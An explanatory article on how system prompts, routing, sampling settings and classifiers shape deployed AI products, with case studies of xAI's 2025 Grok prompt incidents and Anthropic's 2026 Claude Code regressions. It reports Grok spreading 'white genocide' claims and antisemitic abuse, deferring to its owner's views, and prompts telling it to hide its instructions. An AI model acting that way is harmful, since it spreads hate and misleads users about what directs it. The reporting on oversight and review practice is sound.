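# System prompts and model routing as live configuration in AI products

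## What can be changed in a deployed AI product without retraining

An AI product such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) or Grok (from xAI) consists of a language model and the software and text around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company sets by training. Each fixed set of weights is called a model snapshot and usually has a date in its name. Making a new snapshot requires a training run, but the operator, meaning the company that runs the product, can edit the rest of the product while the service is running. The operator can change the standing instructions that precede each conversation, which snapshot answers, the settings that snapshot uses, and the code that runs it on the servers. An edit to any of these that changes the product's behavior is called a configuration change.

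Such changes can reach users within hours because most of them happen on the operator's own machines. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter on how the company ships software, explains that internet companies can release new features on the server side, with nothing to install on customers' computers. By its own count, Google sometimes makes up to 70 launches a week. AI products can also be changed quickly this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited ChatGPT's system prompt (the text an operator places ahead of the user's messages to direct the model) late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to reduce flattery by a new version of its model. The company then needed about 24 hours to move all traffic back to the previous version.

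### From the user's message to the answer

When a user asks an assistant "Why does this script fail?", the question is a small part of what the model receives. The harness, which is the software around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools and sets its parameters, supplies the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles its prompt. The prompt is a list of items, each with a role that sets how much weight its content should have. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The list begins with a system message, whose content OpenAI's server controls. The program on the user's computer supplies the definitions of the available tools, which come next, and the instructions for the particular model, which follow them. The remaining items are a developer message about file permissions and network access,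 any instructions the user has saved, a note of the current folder, and the user's question. OpenAI calls some of this operator-written text a developer prompt.

The list grows as the work goes on, because the harness resends the earlier conversation with every new message. When the model requests a tool, such as one that opens a file, the harness runs it, appends the result and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times before the user sees a reply. Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can handle in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in once it passes a certain length. Consumer apps add other material. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services among the things that reach the model.

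Two products can use the same model snapshot with different system prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which provides current information and encourages certain behaviours. Anthropic updates this prompt periodically, but the updates do not apply to the API, which developers use to send requests from their own programs.

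A router then selects the model and the server that will process the assembled prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches the usage limit, a mini version of each model handles further requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on servers with chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each with its own optimised code. Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that after one server has handled a request, the follow-ups are likely to go to the same server.

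The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving code draws one at random. Sampling settings control this draw. Anthropic's code, for example, considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Another setting, reasoning effort, controls how much intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic chooses a default level for its coding agent, Claude Code, which sends that value with each request, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026. Users can choose another level.

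Finally, automated checks called classifiers run alongside the model and may intervene. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, they examine every request and everything that reaches the model with it, so a web page can trigger one even if the user typed nothing objectionable. Depending on the category, the app blocks the request or re-runs it on a fallback model, which answers when a rule or classifier withholds the requested model.

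| Layer | What it controls | Who can usually change it | How quickly a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | Standing instructions, tone, available tools | The operator's staff; on an API, the developer building on the model | Within hours where the text sits on a server (OpenAI did it in one night); at the next software update where it ships inside an installed program |
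| History and retrieved text | What the model receives about the user and the task | The operator, through the harness; users supply much of the content | From the next request, once the new harness code is live |
| Model selection | Which snapshot answers | The operator; users through a model menu; developers by naming a model | From the next request for a single user; about a day for all of ChatGPT in April 2025 |
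| Server pool and serving code | Which machines run the model, and the arithmetic and token selection on them | The operator's infrastructure engineers | Hours on one platform, up to two weeks across several (one routing fix at Anthropic went out from 4 to 18 September 2025) |
| Reasoning effort and sampling | Amount of reasoning, randomness of wording | The operator sets the default; users and developers can often override it | From the next request |
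| Classifiers and fallback rules | Whether a request gets an answer, and from which model | The operator; users and developers can accept or decline the switch to another model | From the next request after a server-side change |

The first row needs a qualification. Codex's model-specific instructions are part of the program that users install, as Bolin notes, so a correction reaches them only when they update. Instructions are also harder to change during a conversation, because OpenAI reuses computation from earlier calls, which works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one. When a user changes the permission settings during a session, Codex therefore leaves the original instructions in place and adds a message with the new ones at the end, so the model receives both for the rest of the session.

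### Why the same weights behave differently under a different prompt

At each step a language model computes

p(next token | system prompt, history, user's message, answer so far; weights).

In this expression, the weights are constants and everything to the left of the semicolon is a variable. A new line in the system prompt therefore shifts the probabilities for the first word of the answer. The word drawn from those probabilities becomes part of the input for the second word, and so on, so a slight shift at the start can lead to a quite different answer.

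Changing a system prompt can unintentionally make a model perform worse, as happened with Claude Code. In April 2026 Anthropic wanted shorter output, so it added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit most final responses to 100 words. Its engineers later ran ablations, removing lines of the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one evaluation (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), they found that the instruction had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, even though neither model's weights had changed. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, which may be why limiting its words reduced its performance.

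### One prompt edit, from 1% to 100% of traffic

Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to pushes of new code or configuration. The usual precaution is to release a change to a few users before the rest.

Suppose the operator of a chat assistant adds the line "Answer in at most three sentences unless the user asks for more" to the system prompt. The operator first gives the new prompt to 1% of users, called the canary. Google calls the remaining users the control. For an hour, engineers compare the two groups for crashes, failed requests and delays. They find no problems, so they raise the share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with a check before each increase. This procedure is called a staged rollout. At 5% they wait three days even though every metric looks fine, because a user may need several conversations to notice that the assistant has stopped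 mentioning exceptions. This fixed wait is called a soak period. At 25% they run an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned users, and look at ratings and how often people have to ask again. If the new prompt does worse at any stage, they restore the old one, which is called a rollback.

Sources differ on how distinct a canary is from an A/B test. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B testing process, whereas Open Practice Library's *Canary Release* separates the two by purpose, with A/B tests used to find better business outcomes and canaries used to check technical performance. This distinction is hard to maintain for a prompt edit, because the most likely problem is a bad answer.

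Releasing a change to a small share of traffic first limits the harm if the change is faulty. In Google's worked example, a faulty release fails 20% of requests, but because it receives only 5% of traffic, it raises the overall error rate by one percentage point. An increase that small may go unnoticed among errors from other causes, so the operator has to record results for canary and control separately. Google also advises against running several canaries at once, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and warns against judging a change by comparing results before and after it. If an operator switches all users to a new prompt on a Monday, for example, that comparison would be between weekend chat and office work.

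Chat products need to be especially careful about how they split traffic between the canary, which gets a change first, and the control, which doesn't. Google points out that a response from the canary can alter a client's next request, which may then go to the control. In a conversation this would happen constantly, because every answer becomes part of the next prompt. Assigning each user to one version and keeping them on it avoids most of this mixing.

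### Faults that arrive as fluent text

Google's chapter recommends two metrics above the others for its example, a small web service: the HTTP return code, which shows whether a request succeeded, and latency, the time a response takes. When either gets worse, users are usually having trouble. This link is much weaker with a language model. Suppose the three-sentence rule leads the assistant to drop a warning that two medicines interact. The server still returns a success code, and the answer is grammatical, faster and cheaper to produce. An automatic canary check based on errors and speed would pass the edit and might well score it as an improvement.

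On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered a third setting, Extended, which people select when they want more thinking. OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that it was restoring Extended to its previous level on 4 February, 25 days later. The notes do not explain the delay, but less thinking usually makes responses faster, and faster responses trigger few alarms.

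On the Claude API, even an outright refusal by a classifier comes back as a successful response, with status code 200 and "refusal" given as the stop reason, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. If a classifier began to turn away twice as many legitimate requests, the error rate would not change, so someone would have to count responses with that stop reason to detect the increase.

User ratings come closer to measuring quality, but they reveal changes slowly. If a new line in the prompt raises the share of answers marked thumbs-down from 0.5% to 0.55%, the operator needs about 160,000 answers from the group with the new prompt to detect the rise, assuming the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of catching a real effect. For an assistant that gives a million answers a day, that takes 16 days at 1% of traffic and about one day at 25%. A fault that crashed one in five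 requests would be visible within minutes at 1%. Rollout stages timed to catch crashes are therefore too short for prompt edits, unless the operator also scores the answers directly. Unsolicited complaints are even noisier than ratings. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish early reports of worse answers from the normal variation in feedback.

The canary method is still suitable for AI products. Google's list of possible metrics includes correctness, and the chapter leaves it to each service to define acceptable behaviour. But unlike the operator of an ordinary website, an AI operator has no ready-made measure of a bad answer, and it has to build one before bad answers can trigger a halt to the rollout.

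### Where configuration ends

Sending users to a newly trained model is a configuration change, but training the model is not. The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flattering involved new post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how a model responds, and no edit to a prompt or setting could have produced that model. The operator keeps both the old and new weights on its servers and chooses how much traffic each receives. It can raise the new model's share in stages or return users to the old one without retraining either.

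Faults in serving code can also change a product's answers without retraining. In August 2025, errors in Anthropic's token-selection code degraded some of Claude's answers while the model's weights stayed the same. Users can't tell such a fault from a worse model, and the fix is the same as for a bad prompt: restoring the previous version.

Routers and classifiers are harder to place in this category, since they may themselves be trained. OpenAI continuously trains GPT-5's router on signals that include measured correctness and when users switch models manually. This training does not change the answering models' weights, so users experience a change in model selection. But it can change which model answers without anyone making a discrete edit that a staged rollout could hold back.

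## Controlling who can edit the prompt: the Grok episodes of 2025

A staged rollout can limit harm only from edits that pass through it. An employee who can edit the live prompt directly can skip the tests, the canary and the soak period, so control over a prompt starts with who may change it. In 2025 xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, disowned answers from its chatbot Grok three times after changes to the bot's instructions. xAI also owns the social network X, where any user can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply, so many people quickly see the effects of a faulty instruction.

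### What review of a prompt edit requires

Programmers commonly have a colleague read a change to code before it goes live. For a system prompt, that kind of review depends on four things:

- a named author, so that colleagues know whom to ask about a line and why it is there;
- a second approver, who reads the edit before it reaches users and can refuse it;
- a technical block, meaning that the servers run only text that someone has approved;
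- a record of the complete prompt, including anything that other programs add to the file people edit.

A hurried or determined employee can ignore the review rule unless the technical block enforces it. Approvers also need the record, because they may read a file carefully and still not know what the model receives.

Review doesn't have to be slow. A colleague can read a one-line edit in a few minutes, even on a Sunday night, which is when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's prompt. But review only confirms that the company intended an edit, not that the edit is good. This matters for Grok because if the owner wants the bot to favor certain views, an approver who works for him will probably accept the edit.

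### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within days, users posted screenshots of Grok answering that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. The patch was itself a prompt edit. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added an instruction that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

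Grok had also been naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. On 23 February a user posted a line from the search-results section of Grok's prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (reproduced in Latin Times, 2025). The line restricted the evidence Grok could use but did not dictate an answer, which made its effect harder to see. In one exchange that Reason (2025) described, Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title. The user could see the order to ignore the sources only because they had turned on a setting that displays the model's reasoning.

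Babuschkin confirmed on X that the prompt had contained the line. Nolan quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed the change because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He also wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

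By this account, xAI knew who had made the edit, but no second person had approved it and nothing had stopped it from going live. Babuschkin wrote that he wished the employee had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change", which makes approval sound optional. In The Decoder's somewhat different version, xAI's reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went out. xAI needed a technical block if nobody had to approve the edit, or a separate review of prompt text if reviewers overlooked the line among many other changes.

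Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users inspect its prompts. Users did catch the line quickly, but only after Grok had already used it to answer questions in the live product. Their access was also less secure than he implied, since the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin described that instruction as a precaution against Grok accidentally pasting its prompt into ordinary answers.

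A readable prompt doesn't explain everything a bot does. In April, Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as top spreaders of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those controls too.

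### May: an edit that went around the review process

In the next episode, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, according to an xAI statement printed by VentureBeat. xAI said the new text directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated the company's policies. xAI didn't name the topic, but for a day Grok had been answering posts about baseball, video games and HBO's latest name change with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that white farmers there are the victims of a genocide. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has often promoted the claim, which a South African court and experts have rejected.

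An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes a small test by Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received an answer about white genocide. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points. She thought the person had also made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. CNBC got the same kind of reply from several accounts. By Thursday morning the answers had changed, and xAI published its explanation that evening.

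In the statement, xAI admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." So by May xAI had a rule that a second person must approve prompt edits, but the live bot still ran text that nobody had approved. Either no technical block enforced the rule, or the editor had enough access to get past it. Eleven weeks earlier, Babuschkin had described almost the same gap and said that the system was working.

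xAI now made three pledges. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and keep a dated history of every change. It would add "additional checks and measures" so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for faults that automated systems had missed.

Of these measures, the promised additional checks address the actual failure. xAI gave no detail about how they would work or whether they would also apply to its most senior staff. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders review them and helps create a public record, but outsiders see only what xAI uploads, and the published copies may not have stayed current. A monitoring team can't prevent a bad edit, but it shortens the time the edit stays live.

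Nobody outside xAI knows who made the edit. Many reports blame a "rogue employee", a phrase that Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, attributes to the company. The phrase does not appear in xAI's statement. VentureBeat found it in a reply that Grok generated for a user who asked about the incident. xAI's pledge to stop employees from editing the prompt without review implies that an insider was responsible, but the company did not name a person or role.

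The wording of the edit is also unknown. Grok gave users several versions, including one in which it said it had orders to "accept white genocide as real", according to Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against relying on such replies, since chatbots make things up. In its replies to CNBC, Grok cited X users' posts and news reports about its behaviour and then inferred a deliberate adjustment, so at least some of its apparent confessions may have been summaries of other people's guesses.

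Releasing the edit to a canary group of 1% of users first would have caught this fault easily. The remarks appeared in replies to almost any question, so an engineer who read twenty answers would have noticed them. xAI has not said whether prompt edits to Grok normally went through a canary stage. Even if they did, someone who had bypassed the reviewers could probably have bypassed the canary too, unless the same technical block enforced both.

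### July: old instructions from another part of the code

The July episode began with edits that xAI made openly. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

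The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* (2025) reported that xAI added several lines to the Grok prompts in its public GitHub repository at 7:01 PM Eastern time on Sunday 6 July. They included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" as long as Grok could substantiate them well, and never to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly. Fortune (2025) compared the new text with the May version, which had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

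By that Tuesday Grok was posting antisemitic abuse. It called itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with what Grok had called anti-white hate, it recommended Adolf Hitler. Late on Friday 11 July xAI apologised and published an explanation that did not blame the lines added on Sunday. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update* (2025) quotes the explanation at length.

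According to xAI, the cause was an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July to code upstream of the @grok bot, meaning code that runs before the model and prepares its input. The update had the unexpected effect of appending a set of deprecated instructions, old text that xAI no longer meant to use. There were eleven of them. Engineers noticed bad replies on Tuesday morning and ran ablations to find out which lines were responsible. They singled out three:

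- a line that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- a line that told it to pick up a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its reply;
- a line that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

At 3:13 PM on Tuesday, xAI switched the bot off on X. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI then deleted the old instructions, restructured the code, and tested the bot on simulations of the threads that had triggered the problem. It also promised better monitoring tools and new checks before release.

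### Why reading the prompt file was not enough

The @grok bot's harness, like that of Codex, assembles the model's input from parts:

complete prompt = prompt file + instructions added by other code + the thread on X + the user's post.

A reviewer who compares two versions of the prompt file sees only changes to that file, and has nothing to object to if an update leaves it unchanged. A different colleague reviews the update to the upstream code, but sees only the lines that changed. xAI called the July instructions deprecated, so they were presumably already in the system, and a small change elsewhere could switch them back on without either reviewer seeing the sentence about offending people, even if both reviewed carefully.

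Readers of the public GitHub repository were in the same position. The developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. But at least one of the other revived lines had once been public. The Associated Press had found "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" on GitHub in May.

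An operator can close this gap by comparing complete prompts. Before each release, it builds the full prompts for, say, 200 sample posts with both the old and new code, and shows an approver the differences. In July, the same eleven instructions would have appeared in all 200 comparisons. The check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to answer anything.

Someone reading the complete prompt still might have missed the danger. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless when the post is about a football match, but in a thread full of Nazi slogans it leads the model to match those. xAI said the line made Grok prioritize earlier posts in the thread over answering responsibly or refusing. Somebody has to test the prompt on hostile threads to discover that.

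xAI says it does run such tests. Its statement describes standard evaluations before any change to @grok, including trials of the bot's special system prompt against the range of personas found on X. So either the update of 7 July skipped these evaluations, perhaps because nobody regarded it as a change to the prompt, or it went through them and passed. xAI did not explain which. The statement is equally silent on whether the update reached a small share of replies first. Its only description of checks after release concerns technical staff who monitor Grok and feedback from X users.

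The timeline also raises a question about the third pledge from May, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The update went live late in the evening, and xAI says its staff observed bad replies the next morning. Such a team might have seen them overnight, if Grok was producing them by then. xAI has not published an hourly count of replies, so outsiders can't tell whether the team was missing, was slow, or had little to see until American users woke up.

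### The dispute over xAI's explanation

xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Its owner offered other explanations. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on the people who had provoked it. Three days later he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reproduced that post alongside the company's apology.

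Neo-Nazi accounts provoked some of the replies, goading Grok into worse and worse statements, as NPR reported. But Engadget noted that Grok had also produced Nazi references without any prompting. In the most widely shared thread, a user had asked it only to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok supplied the surname Steinberg and added "every damn time", a phrase it then explained with stereotypes about Jews. xAI's line about not being afraid to offend could explain a reply like this, though the instruction to mirror the user's tone explains it less well.

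The dates are a bigger problem for xAI, because the upstream update of 7 July can't have caused two of Grok's earlier replies. More than a day before the update, and before xAI published the new prompt lines on Sunday, Grok wrote that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and use that position to spread "progressive ideologies". In May it had called itself "skeptical" of the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Verge allowed that xAI might have made other, unpublished changes, and the Hollywood remarks did come after Musk had announced an improved Grok.

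The two explanations are largely compatible. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that large language models learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. On this view, the model learned antisemitism in training and the instructions brought it out. xAI's ablations are consistent with this. If removing a line stops the abuse, the line mattered for this model, but another model might not have reacted the same way, and this one may still have had underlying problems.

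The lines from Sunday and the revived instructions from Monday night were both active on Tuesday, unless the published prompt was out of date, and both encouraged Grok to offend. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the public file the same day and deleted the revived instructions soon afterwards. It published no results from its ablations, so nobody outside the company can say how much each set contributed. xAI's account of the upstream code is probably correct, given how specific it is, but it is hard to accept as a complete explanation of Grok's antisemitism because the earlier replies must have had a different cause.

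### Mid-July: repairing Grok 4 through its prompt

xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the same week. Users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. In one test that The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before it answers* (2025) describes, a user asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok 4 searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and cited his position in its reasoning. It did nothing of the kind when someone asked for the best type of mango.

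The published system prompt did not instruct Grok 4 to look up its maker's opinions. Willison, who reproduced the behaviour, thought the most likely explanation was that the model knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for its maker's. An approver with a complete and accurate record of the prompt could still have missed the fault, because it came from how the trained model filled a gap in its instructions.

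The first repair was nevertheless a prompt edit. By 13 July xAI had added a passage telling Grok not to base its own preferences on public statements by its developers, with a comment that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the underlying model was in the works. On 15 July the company announced more changes and linked to the two GitHub commits, which are dated records of the lines changed. In one of them, reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

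The other commit addressed a problem left over from the previous week. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and adopted the name. xAI instructed the model to distrust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that instruction, presumably to close a loophole.

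These edits come closer to the standard for review than anything xAI did earlier in the year. The company announced them, gave its reasons and published the exact text. But it mentioned no tests before release, saying only that it was "actively monitoring" and would adjust further as needed. The revised Grok 4 prompt also still permitted "politically incorrect" claims, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* noted. xAI had removed similar words from the older model's prompt a week earlier.

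Lines like that have measurable effects. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* summarises the results. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the 16 May prompt. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The reporters worked from outside xAI with a list of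 questions and access to Grok's API, so an approver at xAI could have made the same comparison before each edit went live.

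## Testing a prompt or default setting before release: Claude Code in 2026

To run a comparison like the New York Times's before a prompt goes live, an operator has to choose the right tasks, run enough of them, and test the product as users will receive it. In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three faulty changes to Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. The changes had gone through Anthropic's tests, and nobody had bypassed a review, as someone did with Grok in May 2025. Anthropic reversed two of the changes and repaired the third, and it published its account on 23 April.

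### How to compare two versions of a prompt

The basic test uses a fixed set of tasks. For a coding agent, a task might be a folder of code with a known bug and automated checks that pass only once the bug is fixed. Engineers run every task with the old prompt and the new one, keeping the model, harness and reasoning effort the same, and count how many tasks each version solves. Because sampling is random, a version can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so running each task several times reduces this noise.

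If an edit changes several lines and the score falls, removing one line at a time (ablation) can show which line is responsible, but doing this for a 40-line prompt with 900 tasks and three models takes 108,000 runs, before any repeats. Ablation can also miss lines that do harm only together, and testing every pair of the 40 lines would mean 780 versions of the prompt for each model. Anthropic, for example, concluded that its length limit had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

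Every model that will receive the prompt needs its own test. Anthropic wrote the length limit to shorten Opus 4.7's responses, but it also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

The test should also use the exact prompt that the product uses. *Augur* (2026) describes a program for rehearsing how people will react to product changes. In the paper's test, three models had to pick one of five permitted actions in each of 11 cases. They got six to eight cases right with the program's own prompt, but when given a generic prompt, they proposed actions that weren't on the list, such as "rollback", and one model fell from eight correct answers to none. Eleven cases are too few to rank the models, but a fall that large is hard to put down to chance. It mostly reflects answers in the wrong format, so a tester who used the generic prompt would have learned little about the models' judgment.

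Tests also need to cover long sessions, not just single questions, because people work with a coding agent for hours, leave it and come back, and the harness rearranges the history as they go. Engineers can script sessions with dozens of messages and long pauses, and simulate the pauses by moving the software's clock forward.

### 4 March: less thinking by default

When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to "high". Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to "medium".

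Anthropic says it found in internal evaluations before this change that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The team considered that a good trade and explained it to users in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector so that people would notice and change the setting, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April, after 34 days, Anthropic restored the old default. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, now defaults to a still higher level, "xhigh".

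The average score may have made the loss look smaller than it felt to users. Suppose medium effort solves ten percentage points fewer of the hardest tenth of tasks and does just as well on the rest. The overall score falls by one point, but a programmer who mostly brings hard problems sees a much worse tool. Anthropic hasn't published scores by difficulty, so this is only one possible explanation. An evaluation also can't measure how long users are willing to wait for a better answer. An A/B test on a few percent of users might have measured that before everyone got the new default.

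OpenAI made the opposite mistake that July. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes complaints that the new GPT-5.6 Sol, in its highest reasoning mode, exhausted usage limits much faster than the previous model. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI conceded that the highest settings had been too easy to reach, and the company adjusted its defaults.

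### 26 March: a cleanup that repeated itself

Like OpenAI, Anthropic caches computation from earlier calls for reuse. It clears the cache after a period of inactivity, so a user who returns after more than an hour triggers a full recomputation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* summarises comments in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained that in an extreme case, with 900,000 tokens of history, this can use a significant part of the user's allowance.

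On 26 March Anthropic tried to reduce the cost of resuming an idle Claude Code session. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning from the history once, when the session resumed, and then go back to sending everything. Because of a bug, it repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was deleted. The model worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its steps, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The deletions also meant that the stored computation no longer matched the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some people ran out of their allowance faster than expected.

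The change had passed human and automated code review, tests of individual functions and of the whole program, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. All of these missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to reproduce. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

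Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison, the developer who had examined Grok's prompts, had 11 of them open when he read this and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, but an operator can check its own logs to see how many people return after an hour before it decides how much to test this case.

A script could have tested for this bug without judging the model's answers. It would open a session, move the clock forward by 61 minutes, send three messages and count the blocks of reasoning in each request. The count should drop once and then grow again, but with the bug it would have stayed at one.

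An alarm on the live service might also have helped. In February, Willison (2026) had quoted a member of the Claude Code team as saying that the team monitors how often requests reuse cached computation and declares an incident when the rate is too low. The bug lowered that rate in the affected sessions. Anthropic hasn't said whether the alarm went off. If resumed sessions were a small part of all traffic, the overall rate may have barely moved.

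Afterwards, Anthropic reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. Opus 4.7 came out after the fix, so the result is better evidence that future reviews could catch such bugs than that Anthropic could have caught this one in March.

### 16 April: a limit on words

Anthropic began adapting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release. To reduce output tokens, it used several methods, including training, changes to how the product displays reasoning, and the length limits of 25 and 100 words. The limits went through several weeks of internal testing and caused no regression in the evaluations the team ran. Anthropic released them with the model on 16 April.

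The evaluations were too narrow. Engineers discovered this only because their investigation of the earlier complaints included ablations on a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Releasing a prompt and a model on the same day makes both harder to judge. If Opus 4.7 disappointed someone that week, neither the user nor Anthropic could easily tell whether the model or the prompt was the cause. The prompt's effect was easier to isolate among people who stayed on Opus 4.6, because for them only the prompt had changed.

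Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but the overlap between the changes slowed the investigation. Users had both the lower effort and the reasoning bug for twelve days, only the bug for the next three, and neither for the six days before the length limit took effect. Each change also affected different users, and the combined reports looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic did not reproduce it in evaluations or in its staff's own use of Claude Code.

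### How many tasks it takes to detect a 3% drop

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. Assume that the model solved 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. With the usual 5% and 80% thresholds, and a separate random set of tasks for each version, the number of tasks per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm risk, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. This gives

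n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009 ≈ 3,760.

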